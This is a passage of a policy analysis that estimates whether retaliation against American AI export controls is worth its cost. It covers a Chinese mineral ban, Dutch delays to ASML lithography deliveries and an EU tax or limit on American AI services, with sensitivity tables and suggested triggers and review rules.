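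The rule may also have backing in Washington beyond BIS, which issued it. Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, which would make it harder for President Trump to drop it as one agency's mistake. Rhodium also expects fear of Chinese retaliation to help keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls. If so, the threat of retaliation already gives China some benefit, even though China hasn't carried it out.

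The ban would be worthwhile if its chance of ending the truce were below about 4 percent, or if the rule would otherwise last about three and a half years.

### The EU slows lithography deliveries

The next two assessments are for the EU as a whole, in billions of euros. They assume that the United States again cuts Europeans off from frontier models, this time those of every American developer, but leaves older American models on sale.

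*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, published by AI Frontiers during the June 2026 cutoff, predicted that the short-run economic loss would be modest. Other models could do most of the same work, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into public administration. The loss would grow if the cutoff continued and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened.

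Suppose Europeans spend €20 billion a year on the blocked models and get work worth €60 billion. If the best alternative does a sixth less work for the same price, a one-year cutoff costs them €10 billion.

In response, the Dutch government delays €10 billion of ASML's deliveries by a year. Europe would lose about €8 billion if customers cancelled all those orders, but many would probably wait. If customers cancelled a fifth of them, the running cost would be about €2 billion.

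K is 8. The expected cost of American counter-escalation is 6, as in the earlier table for a country that withholds chipmaking equipment. Lost leverage adds another 2, which is what ASML's owners would lose if new rivals took 3 percent of its 2025 profit every year for ten years, starting in the sixth year. The break-even probability is

(8 + 2) / (10 + 2) = 83 percent

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Basis | Break-even at low / high |
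|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of access: EU spending on the blocked models | €10 billion | €20 billion | €40 billion | Assumed | 143% / 45% |
| Quality of local AI: work lost with the best alternative | 3% | 17% | 50% | Assumed | 250% / 31% |
| Duration of the cutoff | 19 days | 1 year | 3 years | Low sourced, others assumed | 1,300% / 39% |
| Counter-escalation: chance of weaker security commitments | 0% | 5% | 15% | Assumed | 58% / 133% |
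| Substitution: share of ASML's profit lost to new rivals | 0% | 3% | 10% | Profit sourced, share assumed | 67% / 125% |
| Delayed orders that customers cancel | 0% | 20% | 60% | Assumed | 80% / 87% |
| Effect on risk: change in the chance of catastrophe | Up 1 in a million | None | Down 1 in a million | Assumed | 88% / 73% |
| Coalition size | Dutch share only | EU | EU, Japan and South Korea | Assumed | 207% / 58% |

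"Local AI" here means the best model Europeans can still use, wherever it comes from. The risk row is based on a catastrophe that would kill all 450 million people in the EU, with each life valued at €10 million, so a one-in-a-million change in its probability is worth €4.5 billion.

EU agreement would be hard to get because of the Dutch share of the costs. The Netherlands has about 6 percent of the EU's economy, so it would get about €0.6 billion of the restored access. If it bore 60 percent of the costs that fall on ASML and its suppliers, its share of K would be €2.5 billion. It would then have a net loss of €1.9 billion even if the United States conceded at once, while the other 26 members would gain €3.9 billion. They could afford to compensate the Dutch, but would have to agree to do so before the measure started.

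The chance of a concession is probably no more than 20 percent, with a range from 10 to 35. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that opening a data centre a year late costs its owner more than 5 percent of its value. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the largest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters this year. If slower deliveries eventually delayed a tenth of a year's construction by a year, the loss would be roughly $3.4 billion, which wouldn't put much pressure on a government that has just cut off its allies on security grounds.

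Washington could also respond by passing the pending MATCH Act, which would restrict ASML's sales to China. ASML expects those sales to provide about 20 percent of its revenue this year (Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Losing them would cost Europe around €7 billion a year if ASML found no other buyers. If slowing deliveries made the bill 20 percentage points more likely to pass, K would rise by 1.4 and the break-even probability would rise to 95 percent.

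European governments are already resisting the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns about it after a meeting of trade ministers on 30 November, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026). Slowing deliveries now could make the EU lose allies in Congress on that issue.

No single change to the non-risk assumptions, within the ranges in the table, makes the lithography measure worthwhile, but two changes together might. If Japan and South Korea joined and the cutoff would otherwise last three years, the break-even probability would be 31 percent, which is within the range for the chance of a concession.

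### The EU taxes or limits American AI services

A tax or limit would apply to the older American models still on sale. Suppose Europeans keep spending €20 billion a year on them. V is still 10, because the cutoff is the same.

The EU could charge a 10 percent tax. If American sellers absorb a quarter of it and customers buy about 10 percent less, the EU collects €1.8 billion and users lose €1.4 billion, so D is 0.4. K is 2. This includes a 30 percent chance of tariffs that cost the EU 4, and a 10 percent chance that Washington also blocks the older models, at a cost of 8. The break-even probability is

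(2 − 0.4) / (10 − 0.4) = 17 percent

The EU could instead limit American services so that a fifth of this spending, €4 billion, moves to European models. Half of that is European value added, but the people and capital involved would have earned 70 percent as much elsewhere, leaving a real gain of 0.6. If European models do 20 percent less work than the older American ones, users lose 2 and D is −1.4. With the same K, the break-even probability is

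(2 + 1.4) / (10 + 1.4) = 30 percent

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Basis | Tax: break-even at low / high | Limit: break-even at low / high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of access: EU spending on the blocked models | €10 billion | €20 billion | €40 billion | Assumed | 35% / 8% | 53% / 16% |
| Duration of the cutoff | 19 days | 1 year | 3 years | Low sourced, others assumed | 396% / 3% | 349% / 18% |
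| Counter-escalation: expected cost | 0 | 2 | 5 | Assumed | 0% / 48% | 12% / 56% |
| Substitution: share of the tax that sellers absorb | 0% | 25% | 50% | Assumed | 21% / 12% | No effect |
| Quality of local AI: work lost with European models | 4% | 20% | 40% | Assumed | Little effect | 18% / 40% |
| Effect on risk: change in the chance of catastrophe | Up 1 in 10 million | None | Down 1 in 10 million | Assumed | 20% / 13% | 32% / 27% |
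| Coalition size | One large member | EU | EU and partners | Assumed | 58% / 6% | 65% / 21% |

Substitution matters for the tax because sellers absorb more of it when customers can easily switch. The coalition row is based on two assumptions. The first is that a member state with a sixth of the EU's economy, acting alone, would face half the counter-escalation expected against the EU. The second is that having partners outside the EU would halve the counter-escalation expected against the EU itself.

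The tax has a low break-even probability because it costs the EU little, but it also puts little pressure on Washington. American sellers would lose only about €1.9 billion a year, assuming they lose 70 cents of profit on each euro of lost sales. The estimated chance of a concession is therefore 10 percent, with a range from 5 to 20, and nearly all of that chance depends on the companies' lobbying.

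The tax becomes worthwhile if the cutoff would otherwise last about 18 months, because it raises money every year, while K is paid only once. A longer cutoff makes the limit worse, because users lose more each year than the small chance of a concession is worth.

Data centres may give the EU better leverage. AI Frontiers points out that developers are short of computing power. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. A developer that relied on European data centres would have its own reasons to oppose a cutoff, though Europe would have to build the data centres first.

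### Which assumptions matter most

The next table ranks the assumptions by how much the expected result changes, in billions, when each one moves from its low to its high value. The chance of a concession is fixed at its central estimate. This works better than ranking by break-even probability, because break-even probabilities of 130 and 1,300 percent both mean that the measure isn't worthwhile.

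The value in brackets is where the answer flips and the measure becomes worth its cost.

| Assumption | Mineral ban | Lithography slowdown | AI tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-escalation | 9.2 (chance of ending the truce below 4%) | 9.0 (never) | 5.0 (expected cost below 1.4) |
| Quality of local AI | Not separate | 5.6 (best alternative does 80% less work) | Little effect |
| Effect on risk | 1.7 (R above 2.9) | 7.2 (risk falls by 2 in a million) | 0.8 (risk falls by 1.6 in 10 million) |
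| Substitution | 0.9 (never) | 7.0 (never) | 0.9 (sellers absorb 60%) |
| Duration | 3.2 (3.5 years) | 1.2 (20 years) | 4.0 (18 months) |
| Value of access | 3.4 (computing worth 3.4 times its rent) | 3.0 (EU spending of €96 billion) | 1.5 (EU spending of €33 billion) |
| Coalition size | Acts through the chance of a concession | 3.0 (never) | 1.0 (partners cut counter-escalation by a third) |

For the limit on AI services, the quality of European models moves the result by 3.2 but never flips it.

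In all three cases, the result depends most on the assumption about counter-escalation. A concession is unlikely, so an extra billion in restored access adds only 100 to 200 million to the expected result, while an extra billion in expected losses from counter-escalation subtracts the full billion. Governments considering retaliation should therefore probably put more effort into predicting the other side's response than into measuring what they lost.

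The order of the last four rows depends a lot on the ranges chosen. Coalition size would rank higher if the table included its effect on the chance of a concession.

The effect on risk, R, is the hardest term to estimate. In the lithography case, lowering the chance of catastrophe by two in a million would turn the expected loss into a gain. If, as assumed earlier, a year of well-used delay halves a 1 percent risk, about four hours of delay would be enough. But a rise in risk of the same size would nearly double the expected loss. If the EU expected a full day's delay, valued at about €62 billion, it would need to be at least 58 percent confident that the delay lowered the risk rather than raising it. An official who can't defend that level of confidence should set R to zero and state that in the assessment.

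### Three errors in combining the numbers

Treating output at risk as a loss would distort the assessment of the mineral ban most. American chip companies had sales of $318 billion in 2024, and a Chinese official could present all of that as the damage from a gallium cutoff, but the modelled loss is about $5 billion. In the earlier example, the target's cost of conceding was equally likely to be anywhere between 20 and 120. A loss of 5 would then never produce a concession, but an official who used 318 would wrongly expect the threat to succeed every time.

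Counting both full restored access and a full slowdown would distort the lithography case, because deliveries resume and the slowdown ends once the United States concedes. Suppose slower deliveries would reduce risk by an amount worth €8 billion if they continued. S is then 6, and the break-even probability is (8 − 6) / (10 − 6), or 50 percent. Adding the 8 to V as well would lower it to (8 − 6) / (18 − 6), or 17 percent. The measure would then wrongly appear worthwhile, since the estimated chance of a concession is 20 percent.

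Leaving out later rounds of escalation would reverse the conclusion for the mineral ban. If China counted only the first American response, the cost of a collapsed truce would be 10 instead of 40. K would fall to 1.5 and the break-even probability to 11 percent, below the estimated 15 percent chance of success.

Later rounds are common in this dispute. China's controls covered 17 critical minerals by May 2025, according to *China, Mineral Coercion, and US National Security Risks* (Hendrix, 2025). In June 2026, during the truce, China put 10 more American companies on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement (Seth, 2026, *US-China rare earth clash 2.0*). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected each new round of Chinese mineral restrictions to do more damage and be harder to offset.

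It is hard to know how many rounds to count. With the same pattern of doubling costs, ten rounds would cost 100 on average and raise the break-even probability to 75 percent. A government should at least show the result for one round and for several.

### Rules to set in advance

Before a measure starts, an official can decide what triggers it, what the first step is, when to review it and what would end it. The table gives possible rules for each case.

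| Rule | Mineral ban | Lithography slowdown | AI tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | By 17 February 2027, BIS has refused most licences for data centres already serving Chinese customers | The cutoff covers at least two developers and has lasted six months | The cutoff has lasted six months and covers new models |
| First step | Stricter checks on graphite exports only | A 60-day pause in approving new export licences, with no delay to machines already due | A tax law with the first payment due a year later |
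| Review date | 60 days after the first step | Before the pause delays any machine | One month before the first payment |
| Signs to stop | Truce talks break down, or minerals reach American buyers through other countries | Washington threatens ASML's parts, or customers cancel a fifth of affected orders | Expected tariffs cost more than €1.4 billion, or sellers pass on the whole tax |

A trigger should be something both sides can observe. China's vague threat of countermeasures in November lets it choose when to act, but American officials can't tell how to avoid retaliation. A precise trigger gives them a reason to act, though a government that ignores its own trigger loses credibility. China's pause ends three weeks before the licence deadline, so the trigger suggested for China would also require another short extension of the pause.

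The first step should be easy to reverse. China's temporary pauses are a useful model because they expire unless the government renews them. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, told Global Times that clear signals help companies prepare for changes in supply. Such signals reduce disruption at home but also give foreign buyers time to stockpile.

Before taking even that step, a government can ask BIS for a small change to its rule, such as a higher computing threshold, which would restore some access without retaliation. BIS is still accepting comments, and Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way the rule adds linked data centres together as key issues to raise.

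At the review date, the government should ignore costs it can no longer recover. In the lithography case, it needs an 83 percent chance of success to justify starting, but only 2/12, or 17 percent, to justify continuing once it has paid all of K. For the mineral ban, the chance needed to justify continuing is less than 1 percent because the ban costs so little to maintain. China could therefore keep a failing ban in place indefinitely at little cost.

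At that point, though, most counter-escalation may still be to come. If keeping the mineral ban for another quarter has a 2 percent chance of ending the truce, the threshold for continuing rises to about 6 percent, and much higher if talks are going badly. The signs that it is time to stop should therefore include the other side's preparations to escalate as well as losses at home. The government should also name the official who can end the measure, because the companies that benefit from it will argue for keeping it.
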